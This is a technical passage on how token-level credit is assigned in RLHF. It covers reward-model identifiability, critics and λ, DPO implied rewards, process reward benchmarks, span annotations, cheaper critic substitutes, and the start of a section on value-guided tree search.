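A critic can exactly predict the average score of repeated continuations and still give credit that people would reject, because the scores come from a reward model. That model learned from people's choices between whole responses, in which nobody marked the good and bad parts. Token-level credit can therefore reflect what people valued only as far as this can be inferred from those choices.

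### What comparisons can identify

Suppose users ask for a pancake recipe without eggs. Some answers name a substitute for the eggs, and some give quantities in grams. If the substitute adds $a$ to an answer's score and the grams add $b$, the Bradley-Terry model becomes a logistic regression:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(a\,d_{\text{substitute}} + b\,d_{\text{grams}}\big)$$

Each $d$ is 1 if only $y_1$ has the feature, −1 if only $y_2$ has it, and 0 otherwise.

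If every answer has both features or neither, the comparisons determine only the sum of the two values. A win rate of 88% for answers with both means that $a + b = 2$, but values of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 3 and −1 fit equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind won't narrow them down. Adding answers with just one feature lets us estimate each value separately. If answers with only the substitute beat answers with neither 82% of the time, $a$ is 1.5. If answers with only the grams beat them 62% of the time, $b$ is 0.5.

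A handful of such answers is not enough. With these values and 1,000 comparisons, the standard errors are:

| Comparisons | Error of $a$ | Error of $b$ | Error of $a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All between both features and neither | No estimate | No estimate | 0.10 |
| 980 as above, 10 with each feature alone against neither | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 500 with each feature alone against neither | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

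In the middle row, a reward model would predict most choices well but give little indication of which feature people liked. A real reward model also has to learn the features, from thousands of candidates that include length and style. When the data don't determine how to divide credit between features, the division depends on the network's starting weights and training procedure.

The problem would partly remain even with a perfect reward model. Suppose the policy includes both features in half its answers and neither in the rest, and always names the substitute first. The value is 1 at the prompt and rises to 2 once the substitute appears. An exact critic therefore gives the substitute an advantage of 1 and the grams an advantage of 0, even if annotators cared only about the grams. The substitute gets the credit because the grams are certain to follow it.

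A wrong split in the reward model changes none of these values as long as the policy keeps the two features together, but it starts to matter when training separates them. If the reward model assigns all the credit to the substitute, the policy can drop the grams without losing reward. The direct remedy is to write answers that have only one of the features and ask annotators to compare them.

### Whether step labels would be easier to learn from

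Labels for every step seem to contain far more information than one label per response. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the difference can be much smaller than it looks. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in each attempt add up to the observed total. With $N$ attempts of $H$ steps, the estimate $\hat r$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

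$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true average total reward of a policy $\pi$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average under the fitted rewards, and $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions the learner considers. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward function and that one fixed policy generated the attempts independently. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits a pair to how often the data-generating policy did.

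Researchers had feared that the bound would have to use the same factor computed over whole attempts, which can be exponentially larger. Under the theorem's conditions, learning from totals instead increases the bound by at most a factor that grows as a power of $H$. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie extend the result to Bradley-Terry preferences, where the error also grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

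$C(\pi)$ can be very large for language models. When different paths share states, data on the first half of one attempt and the second half of another also cover a new attempt that combines them. In text, the new combination is a new prefix. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that for token-by-token generation their coefficient essentially becomes the one for whole attempts, because the last state contains the entire response. If a policy makes every token of some 400-token response 5% more probable than the data-generating policy did, it writes that response about 300 million times as often. The theorem is then no longer reassuring, unless a network generalizes between prefixes in ways that the theorem doesn't describe.

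Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a policy's *total* reward is nearly right. Rewards for single steps can be wrong as long as the errors cancel. The theorem is about finding a good policy, and it doesn't guarantee that the fitted rewards credit the same steps a person would.

Another of their theorems shows that, when continuations are available, the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward, because advantages along an attempt add up, on average, to its return minus a constant. Using the value after each step as its reward can produce a worse policy. A ten-step solution with an 80% chance of success after every step would receive a total reward of 8, while a two-step solution certain to succeed would receive 2. This is a reason to judge a critic's credit by changes in value rather than by the values themselves.

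### What people judge when they compare

The regression above assumes that people choose the response with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested this assumption for segments of behaviour, such as a few moves in a game. One model of preference uses the sum of rewards within the segment. Their alternative uses regret, the amount by which the segment falls short of the best possible play:

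$$\text{regret}(\text{segment}) = V^*(\text{start}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(\text{end})\Big]$$

where $V^*$ is the value under an optimal policy and each move has a predictable result. Suppose every move costs 1 point until the player reaches a goal. Two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it both total −2. Their regrets are 0 and 4, since the player who moved away has wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. Most people would prefer the moves towards the goal.

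To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues taught subjects the rules and rewards of a delivery game and asked them to choose between pairs of short routes. After excluding subjects who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model fit these preferences better than summed reward, but neither fit closely. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively, for the route the person chose.

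For whole responses to the same prompt, the two models make identical predictions. Both responses start from the same prefix, so $V^*(\text{start})$ cancels, and no reward remains after the end. RLHF's usual comparisons therefore don't depend on which model is right and can't show which one is. Token scores give the same differences between finished responses whether they represent rewards or optimal advantages.

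The summed-reward and regret models make different predictions when people compare fragments. In the *Frankenstein* example, neither "Percy Shelley" nor "Mary Shelley" has earned any reward yet, so the summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. The best completion scores 1 after "Percy Shelley" and 2 after "Mary Shelley", so their regrets are 1 and 0, and the regret model favours "Mary Shelley", the right name. PPO's exact critic favours the wrong name, with an advantage of 0.3 against −0.2 for the right one. People who judge by regret compare each fragment with the best possible continuation, while the critic predicts what the current policy will do. Their marks on a fragment can therefore disagree with the critic's advantages even when the critic is accurate.

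Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens if people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by summed reward. The developer then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and mistakes it for a reward. This is harmless if the learned function matches the optimal advantage exactly, because the same policies remain optimal. In practice it can be off by a constant, and that error adds up with every step. Using the learned function as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. In 73 of those 75, the direction of the change matched the researchers' prediction, which was based on whether the errors rewarded going round in circles or stopping.

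If people compared only text fragments of equal length, a constant error in every token's reward would cancel out and go undetected. An error of 0.01 per token would give the policy an extra point of reward for every 100 tokens it wrote. Comparisons between complete responses of different lengths rule out most of this error.

Instructions may also affect which rule annotators follow. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports preferences collected from people trained to judge by regret. A developer who wants judgments of fragments could at least tell annotators whether to assess the text so far or where it is likely to lead.

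### Verifiers trained on final answers

Mathematics provides the clearest comparison with human labels, because people can mark a step as wrong without deciding how much they like it. Early verifiers, such as those of Cobbe and colleagues in 2021, were trained to predict only whether a solution's final answer was correct. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that training a policy on final answers alone led to about as many correct answers as training it with step-by-step feedback, but that correct reasoning required either step-by-step feedback or a reward model that imitated it.

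In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of the solutions used to train a verifier. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports an improvement of about 8% over training with final-answer labels. This figure measures success on mathematics problems, so it doesn't show where the verifier assigned credit.

ProcessBench tests that directly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes it as a collection of solutions by various language models to problems from four sets of increasing difficulty. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A verifier that finds the first error in 30% of the flawed solutions and clears 90% of the sound ones scores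 45.

Nikulkov used this benchmark to test a model trained to predict its own final score at every token. For this test, the model was trained on mathematics solutions with only the final answer labeled. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports results for a model trained on step labels from repeated continuations.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
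|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates of continuations | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 27.7 |
| Final answers only, 8 billion parameters | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Step labels, 72 billion parameters | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

A model can learn a good deal about where errors are from final answers alone, but it trails the step-labelled model by 18 points on the easiest problems and 43 on the hardest. Some unknown part of that gap is due to model size. The grader that Zhang and colleagues trained on human step labels averaged 56.5 on the same benchmark, so the gap between final-answer labels and human labels may be closer to 12 points than 33.

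The low score for continuations fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding, in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling*, that scores based on continuations barely differed between correct and incorrect steps. The benchmark contributes to this by counting every step after the first error as incorrect, including one that corrects the error and raises the chance of success.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows an outcome-trained model whose step scores fluctuate with little relation to correctness. This evidence is weaker because it consists of two case studies from a dataset that labels steps using continuations instead of human judgment.

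Better training cannot fully close the gap, because the two kinds of label mean different things. *AutoPSV* (2024) marks a step as an error when an outcome verifier's estimated chance of success drops by more than a set threshold. It would also mark a correct step that begins a difficult method, because that step lowers the chance of success too.

### Assuming that one bad step spoils the response

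Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, tried to make outcome labels informative about correctness by assuming that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong. Their model predicts the probability $p_t$ that each prefix contains an error, and training compares a single pooled prediction with the outcome.

The obvious way to pool is to take the highest probability. When they tried it, the model learned to give meaningful predictions only at the final prefix and a trivial value everywhere else. The final prefix contains the whole solution, so it is enough to predict the outcome. Their replacement is a weighted average that favours high probabilities:

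$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

With error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37. The pooled value is 0.52 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the early ones still affect the pooled value, but a prefix with a suspected error gets the most weight.

Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that with a small enough $\alpha$ and unlimited data, the true labels minimize the loss. The proof assumes that correct prefixes appear reasonably often in successful solutions compared with failed ones. If the policy always reaches a wrong answer from a correct prefix, we can't use outcomes to distinguish that prefix from a mistaken one. On mathematics, they report better error detection than earlier outcome-trained models.

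The weakest-link assumption doesn't apply to preferences. Annotators can prefer a response with a clumsy sentence because the rest is more useful, and the less accurate wedding-dress summary won by four votes to three. Credit was learnable in mathematics partly because of the extra knowledge about how steps combine. Nobody has an equally reliable rule for how the parts of an essay or a piece of advice combine into a preference.

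### Spreading the reward model's score over tokens

Another group of methods divides a finished reward model's score among the tokens. The idea goes back to RUDDER, a 2019 method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues for tasks with delayed rewards. *RED* (2024) summarizes RUDDER's central argument that two versions of a task have the same optimal policies if they differ only in when rewards arrive and every policy has the same expected return in both. Developers may therefore move reward from the end of a response to earlier tokens.

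This freedom makes redistribution safe in principle, but it also means that any split with the right total passes. Suppose that in the recipe example grams are worthless without a substitute. An answer with neither feature scores 0, the substitute alone scores 1, the grams alone score 0 and both together score 2. Here is how different rules divide the 2 points:

| Rule | Substitute | Grams |
|---|---|---|
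| Change in score, substitute written first | 1 | 1 |
| Change in score, grams written first | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

*RED* credits each token with the reward model's output after the token minus its output before. This needs no extra training, but it relies on the model's outputs for incomplete responses, which are mostly noise. In an ordinary reward model with 4 billion parameters, Nikulkov measured a mean squared change of 8.12 per token, a typical jump of 2.8 points. If the outputs were exact expected final scores, the mean squared changes would add up to the variance of the final score, so over 400 tokens, final scores would need an implausible standard deviation of 57 points. With Nikulkov's additional loss terms, the mean squared change fell to 0.26.

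*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) assigns credit to tokens using attention weights, the proportions in which a network draws on earlier tokens when it computes its final output. Each token receives the final score multiplied by its weight. Since the weights can't be negative, every token gets credit of the same sign, and a false claim in a well-liked answer earns a positive reward. The sign is also arbitrary, because developers can add any constant to the scores for a prompt without changing how its answers compare.

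In Nikulkov's comparison on ProcessBench, an attention-based model averaged 24.7, while the model trained to predict final scores averaged 44.9. So attention identified errors poorly in the one direct test against human step labels. However, the test used mathematics, and the method is meant to speed up RLHF.

Shapley values come from the theory of fair division. For a response with $n$ parts, let $v(S)$ be the score of a version that contains only the parts in $S$. The Shapley value of part $i$ is its average contribution over every order in which the parts could arrive:

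$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the recipe example, the substitute adds 1 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, for an average of 1.5. *SCAR* (2025) gives the policy each value as a reward when the corresponding token or span ends. A setting controls how much of the original score stays at the end of the response.

*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) criticizes attention-based and similar methods as heuristics without a uniquely justified rule for dividing the score. Shapley values have such a justification because they are the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. But those conditions only govern how the scores from $v$ are divided, so a division can satisfy them all even when the reward model is wrong. A response split into 20 parts has over a million subsets, nearly all of them broken text that no annotator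 ever compared, and the reward model's score for such text may mean very little.

None of these methods involves people marking the parts of a response. Faster training or a higher final reward can't show that the credit matches human judgment, because every division of the credit with the right total has the same optimal policies. At best, they show that a division reflects the reward model well enough to reduce noise.

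### Token rewards implied by direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or critic. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against a frozen reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that the trained policy contains a reward for each token. When the only score comes at the end, the reward for a token before the last one is

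$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the policy that is optimal given the KL penalty. The equation holds exactly only if training has reached that optimum.

In the *Frankenstein* example with $\beta = 0.02$, if we take the table's chances as the reference model's, the implied reward is −0.97 for "Percy Shelley" and 0.01 for "Mary Shelley". These signs match what a person would mark and are the opposite of the signs of the PPO advantages, though both kinds of credit are correct for the policy they describe.

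Rafailov and colleagues prove that token rewards of this form can represent any reward function consistent with the preference model, up to changes that leave the preferences and the optimal policy the same. The proof covers only what a model can represent, and how close training comes to the right rewards depends on the data.

Their evidence on this point is an illustration. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the salary offer from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. In a figure that colours tokens by implied reward, the two false details stand out while the other tokens change little. An appendix has more examples.

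The researchers planted the errors themselves, so they knew where the faults were, but no annotator marked anything and there is no error rate. The display also doesn't control for surprise. A salary of 250k for this job is surprising as well as false, and the model might react to any unusual detail. Replacing the 38k with an equally surprising figure that the post did contain would help show whether the model reacts to the error or to the surprise. Rafailov and colleagues call the result qualitative and ask for a large-scale study.

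Another single example suggests the opposite. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across a response, although it lowered them for several wrong tokens. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that updates to implied rewards depend on the exact tokens and not only on their meaning, so training can lower the reward of a response that means the same as a preferred one but uses different words.

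The credit also shifts during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) learns a weight for each token alongside DPO. The 20% of tokens with the highest weights early in training had a 33.6% overlap with the top 20% at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance. Some change is expected because early weights are less reliable, but anyone who uses credit from a single checkpoint should check that it is stable.

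Nikulkov's experiments offer better evidence than coloured tokens. Halfway through a response, the sum of implied rewards predicted the preferred response 74% to 80% of the time, while ordinary reward models were mostly near chance. By the end, the sum was right 78% to 84% of the time, less often than ordinary reward models. On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter model with implied rewards averaged 43.2, close to the 44.9 of Nikulkov's own method. Implied rewards therefore contain information about the parts of a response, and they perform roughly as well as other models trained without step labels.

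### Asking people to mark the parts

The most direct evidence about preferences would come from people marking the parts of a response they like and dislike. Wu and colleagues (2023) used such feedback to give policies local rewards for several objectives. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) collected a newer dataset that also shows how much people agree.

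Four annotators read pairs of long answers to questions about documents such as news articles and restaurant reviews. They highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each, and chose the better answer. The 277 annotated responses have 1,303 disliked spans and only 145 liked ones. The highlights contain about 115,000 words, or around 80 per span, so even this fine-grained feedback is much coarser than token-level feedback.

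All four annotators worked on a shared set of 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement on the exact spans was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so someone who skipped a span that another annotator highlighted may still have agreed that it was bad.

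This limits how useful such data is for testing a critic. If two people rarely highlight the same words, even ideal credit would match neither person's highlights well. Leaving a span unmarked also doesn't mean the annotator was neutral about it. It would be fairer to show annotators a span that someone else marked and ask whether they agree, or to compare the critic's value changes on disliked and liked spans in the same response, ignoring unmarked text.

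The extra annotation time is not much of an obstacle. Annotating a pair with spans and reasons took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than choosing the better answer alone, because careful reading took most of the time in both cases.

CH-Wang and colleagues used the feedback to train better policies. They had a language model rewrite the disliked spans one at a time and labeled each version as preferred to the one before. Human judges rated the resulting model at 1634 Elo points, compared with 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices, which implies a win rate of about 73%. The confidence interval for the difference is wide, from 4 to 247 points. Training on direct comparisons between the original answer and the final rewrite did almost as well, at 1612, so much of the benefit may come from having better answers to learn from. They did not check that each edit was an improvement.

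*Text2Grad* (2025), which turns written feedback on summaries into rewards, compared labels for spans with labels for individual tokens. The token-level labels covered about 70% of all tokens, mostly verbs and function words, and led to much worse results. Spans derived from human feedback did better than the token-level labels but worse than spans from a language model's feedback. A test of a critic should probably use phrases or sentences too, since people have no stable opinion about most single words.

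### Finding the source of a disagreement

When a critic's credit differs from people's marks, the critic, the policy's habits or the reward model may be responsible. A tester can separate them by taking a span from a finished response, having an editor correct or remove it, and making three comparisons:

| Measurement | Compared with | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the critic's value across the span | Change in the rollout reference | An error in the critic |
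| Change in the rollout reference | Effect of the edit on the reward model's score | The policy's habits, such as correcting a mistake later |
| Effect of the edit on the reward model's score | People's choices between the original and the edited response | An error in the reward model |

In the recipe example, an exact critic gives the grams no credit, although removing them lowers the score. Only the second row shows a difference, and neither the critic nor the reward model needs repair. If people don't care about the removal but it lowers the score by 0.5, the reward model is at fault, as the third row indicates.

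If an edit changes the true score by 0.4, people choose the better version 60% of the time, so the human comparison needs about 100 choices to put that rate two standard errors above chance. Asking for one choice on each of 100 spans of the same kind, such as invented facts, is more practical than asking for 100 choices on a single span. At the pace of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators, this would take around 12 hours of work. Nobody appears to have made all three comparisons on a critic trained on human preferences.

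## Deciding what an imperfect critic can be used for

Whether a critic is good enough depends on what a developer does with it. In policy training with λ = 1, a critic with poor intermediate values can still help, because its errors cancel on average. In guided generation, the critic's values steer the choice of text directly, so it has to rank possible continuations correctly, and no observed score corrects its mistakes.

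### Why errors cancel at λ = 1

Leaving aside PPO's limits on each update, the policy's update multiplies each token's advantage by the gradient of that token's log-probability. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $G_t - V(s_t)$. The average contribution of the subtracted prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V(s_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) \mid s_t\big] = V(s_t) \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid s_t) = V(s_t)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

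because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1. Suppose the policy writes "Ash" 70% of the time and "Smoke" 30%, and a single parameter shifts probability from "Smoke" to "Ash". The gradient is 0.3 when the policy writes "Ash" and −0.7 when it writes "Smoke". If the critic predicts 5, the two contributions are 0.7 × 0.3 × 5 and −0.3 × 0.7 × 5, which add up to zero. The same happens with any other prediction, so a critic that has learned nothing about partial responses still leaves the expected update correct.

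An imperfect critic can still reduce noise. The mean squared advantage, a rough measure of noise, is the variance of the return plus the square of the critic's error. Suppose answers to a prompt score 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Having no critic is equivalent to predicting 0, so the mean squared advantage at the first token is 1² + 10² = 101. A critic that outputs 10 at every token of every answer lowers it to 1.

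An exact critic would do better, because less of the score remains uncertain as the answer goes on. If the uncertainty resolves evenly, the mean squared advantage averages about 0.5 over the answer. At λ = 1, exact intermediate values would therefore help roughly as much as doubling the number of answers in each batch. They would help more if outcomes become clear early, and *PS-PPO* found that success rates on mathematics problems often stabilize well before the end of a solution. Real critics would help much less, since those in Chen and colleagues' benchmark were only slightly more accurate than the prompt's average.

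The errors cancel only if the prediction doesn't depend on the token whose advantage it is used to compute, or on any later token. For example, a predictor that used the whole response to predict its score perfectly would make every advantage zero, so the policy would learn nothing.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this problem. Its method, POISE, replaces the critic with a linear model that takes as input the policy's hidden states and its uncertainty about each token. POISE samples two responses to each prompt and predicts the baseline for each one from the other. Predicting the baseline from the same response instead lowered average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 50.1% to 40.7%. An ordinary critic avoids the problem because it reads only the prefix, as long as it makes its predictions before training on the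 same responses.

### How errors reach the policy below λ = 1

Let $e(s) = V(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the critic's error at a prefix. Expanding the sum of TD errors gives the average advantage that PPO assigns to a token:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat A_t \mid s_t, y_t] = A^\pi(s_t, y_t) - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1} e(s_{t+k}) \;\Big|\; s_t, y_t\Big]$$

The error at the current prefix, $e(s_t)$, cancels as before, but the errors at later prefixes remain because the choice of $y_t$ affects which prefixes come next. Yuan and colleagues argue that lowering the policy's λ is harmless, but their argument shows only that the subtracted prediction cancels, not that these later errors do.

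For example, suppose "Certainly" and "Perhaps" are equally good openings, but the critic overrates the first 20 prefixes after "Certainly" by 0.3. The estimated advantage of "Certainly" is then too high by $0.3\,(1-\lambda^{20})$, which is 0.19 at λ = 0.95, 0.05 at λ = 0.99 and zero at λ = 1. In a 400-token response whose score has a variance of 1, a typical token changes the true value by 0.05, so at λ = 0.95 the error would be almost four times that size.

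Errors do no harm if they are the same after every possible next token. A critic that is 0.2 too high everywhere adds about 0.2 to the advantage of any token followed by a long continuation, so it doesn't favour one such token over another. But a token that ends the response has no later prefixes, so it gets no such increase. PPO would therefore favour continuing over stopping, whereas Yuan and colleagues observed responses getting shorter.

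### Cheaper substitutes for a critic

The simplest substitute for a critic is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, which RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts from each response's score. GRPO includes the response's own score in the average. With $K$ responses per prompt, this multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/K$ but doesn't change its direction. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes how much each prompt counts.

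Group averages are especially useful with human preferences because subtracting one response's score from another's removes the arbitrary offset the reward model gives all responses to the same prompt.

The average is noisy when the group is small. If scores for a prompt have a variance of 1, RLOO's mean squared advantage is $1 + 1/(K-1)$, which is 2 for two responses and 1.14 for eight. Larger groups mean fewer prompts for the same computation. Choi and colleagues show that with $B$ responses in total and $m$ per prompt, the covariance of the update is

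$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{within}} + m\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}}{B}$$

where the two matrices measure how much updates vary within a prompt and between prompts, for a fixed baseline. In their tests on 17 benchmarks, RLOO with two responses per prompt averaged 56.4%, almost the same as the 56.8% of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with eight. The greater variety of prompts seems to have made up for the noisier average.

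*Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) keeps the critic but makes it smaller. Its method, AsyPPO, averages the values of two small critics. Both start from the same pretrained model and would give nearly identical values if they trained on the same data, so AsyPPO splits the responses to each prompt between them. Two 1.7-billion-parameter critics successfully guided a 14-billion-parameter policy, which a single critic of that size failed to do.

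AsyPPO also doesn't update the policy on the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn there. Skipping these tokens added about 6 points of accuracy in one setup, so AsyPPO's gains may not all come from more accurate values. Agreement also doesn't show that the critics are right, since two critics that gave the same value throughout a response would agree too.

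*PS-PPO* reduces the compute needed for updates but assigns the same credit as GRPO. It trains on only the beginning of each response, up to a random cutoff, which tends to fall where the outcome already seems settled. If a token is kept with probability $\xi$, its update is weighted by $1/\xi$ (double for a token kept half the time), so the expected update is the same as for the full response.

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest by removing the observed score from policy training. Its method, decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO), trains a value model on rated responses and then freezes it. The model also takes sample answers from a policy as input, so that it can infer how that policy tends to write. DVPO uses the model's output for each token as the advantage. If the values were exact, the expected policy update would be correct, and the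 missing baseline would only add noise. But any error in the relative values of two tokens enters the policy update in full.

Huang and colleagues argue that pretraining loses no information, because a PPO critic learns only from a reward model, which learned from the same data. Pretraining loses none of the information in the human judgments, but the reward model can also score new responses, and a PPO critic learns from these what scores the current policy's openings lead to. In the *Frankenstein* example, the value of the right name rose from −0.1 to 1.1 as the policy learned to stop, and a frozen model could reflect this change only through new sample answers. Their proof that the two approaches give similar updates assumes that both sets of values are nearly correct, which is in doubt.

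| Method | Source of the advantage | Cost | Main result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsyPPO | Observed score and two small critics | 20% less peak memory than PPO | About 3 points above GRPO with a 14-billion-parameter policy | Automatic check |
| POISE | Observed score and a linear predictor | Two responses per prompt, no large critic | 50.1%, against 49.3% for PPO | Automatic check |
| *PS-PPO* | Observed score and a group average | 33–45% less time per update than other critic-free methods | Accuracy similar to DAPO | Automatic check |
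| DVPO | Frozen value model | 30–40% less memory and 30–45% less time than existing methods | 39.2 on Arena-Hard, against 36.3 for PPO and 34.1 for GRPO | Preference data |

POISE gives every token in a response the same advantage, yet it did about as well as PPO with a critic that estimates a value for each token. The critic's token-level values seem to have added little in that experiment.

DVPO's result is for an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. When training started from a base model of the same size, DVPO beat PPO by only 0.1 points on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. A language model judges the answers on Arena-Hard, and DVPO's training data also came from language-model ratings, so neither result directly measures what people prefer.

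### Does preference training need finer credit?

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) questioned whether preference training needs PPO. Simpler methods that treat the whole response as one action, including RLOO, matched or beat PPO on preference tasks. These results do not by themselves show that credit for individual tokens is unnecessary.

Comparing PPO with RLOO doesn't show what accurate token-level credit would achieve. At λ = 1, the two methods have the same expected update apart from PPO's limits on updates, so the better one may just have less noise or better settings. Below λ = 1, PPO does use the critic's credit, but a poor result could mean that the critic's errors outweighed the benefit of token-level credit.

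In theory, accurate credit would be very valuable. With an exact critic and λ = 0, each token's advantage is the change in value at that token. In a 400-token response whose score has a variance of 1, the squared advantage would average 1/400, compared with 1 if each token's advantage were the response's score minus the prompt's average. VinePPO also improved training on mathematics problems by replacing the critic with repeated continuations. It is therefore more likely that critics failed to supply useful credit than that such credit has no value.

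Huang and colleagues report a rare measurement of PPO critics on preference data. At the end of training, the critics of two models picked the better-rated of two responses 60.6% and 57.6% of the time on UltraFeedback, the dataset used in training. The frozen value models did so 68.1% and 64.5% of the time. On human comparisons from a different dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the critics were right 57.5% and 53.8% of the time, and the frozen models 63.3% and 60.8%. The PPO critics' accuracy is low, but the test uses whole responses from other models, and a critic could fail it and still predict fairly well how responses will turn out from its own policy's prefixes.

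Evidence on the best λ for preferences is mixed. Ahmadian and colleagues' results favoured λ = 1, while Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, found 0.95 close to the best for their method, KLQ. KLQ has no separate objective for the policy. It defines the value of choosing token $y$ after prefix $s$ as

$$Q(s,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} + V(s)$$

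and fits this to the same kind of mixed target that PPO's critic can use, by squared error. If a token turns out better than $Q$ predicted, training raises $Q$, which tends to make the token more probable. Brown and colleagues prove that with exact fits, the resulting sequence of policies would be the same as for a modified version of PPO.

In tests with 1-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF dialogues, KLQ reached about the same reward as PPO. A language-model judge preferred KLQ's responses to PPO's at every KL penalty tested, but each comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset.

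Values of λ above 0.95 sometimes learned faster early in training. That makes sense because KLQ's value output starts with random weights, so its predictions are least reliable at the beginning. The comparison was small and noisy, and its results may not apply to PPO, but it supports the view that bootstrapping is less risky with short responses.

A better test of finer credit would repeat VinePPO's experiment with a preference reward model. It would train three copies of the same policy, one with credit from a group average, one with credit from a critic, and one with credit from repeated continuations. If the continuations brought no improvement even with low noise, finer credit would probably be unnecessary for that task.

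### Using a critic to guide the search for a response

Developers usually discard the critic after training. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to choose text. Their method, PPO-MCTS, is based on Monte Carlo tree search, which also helped the program AlphaGo play Go at a superhuman level. Before writing each token, PPO-MCTS builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps:

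1. **Selection:** starting from the current text, it follows the most promising branches until it reaches a prefix that it hasn't yet explored.
2. **Expansion:** the policy proposes its $k$ most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. **Evaluation:** the critic predicts the value of the prefix. The method doesn't generate a full continuation to check this prediction.
4. **Backup:** the method updates the average values and visit counts of all the branches that led to the prefix.

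The first step chooses the branch with the highest sum of estimated value and an exploration bonus:

$$Q(s,y) + c\,\pi(y \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,y)}$$

Here $N(s)$ and $N(s,y)$ count the visits to the prefix and to the branch, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Liu and colleagues give the example of finding a positive ending for "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...". The policy's most probable next word is "bad".

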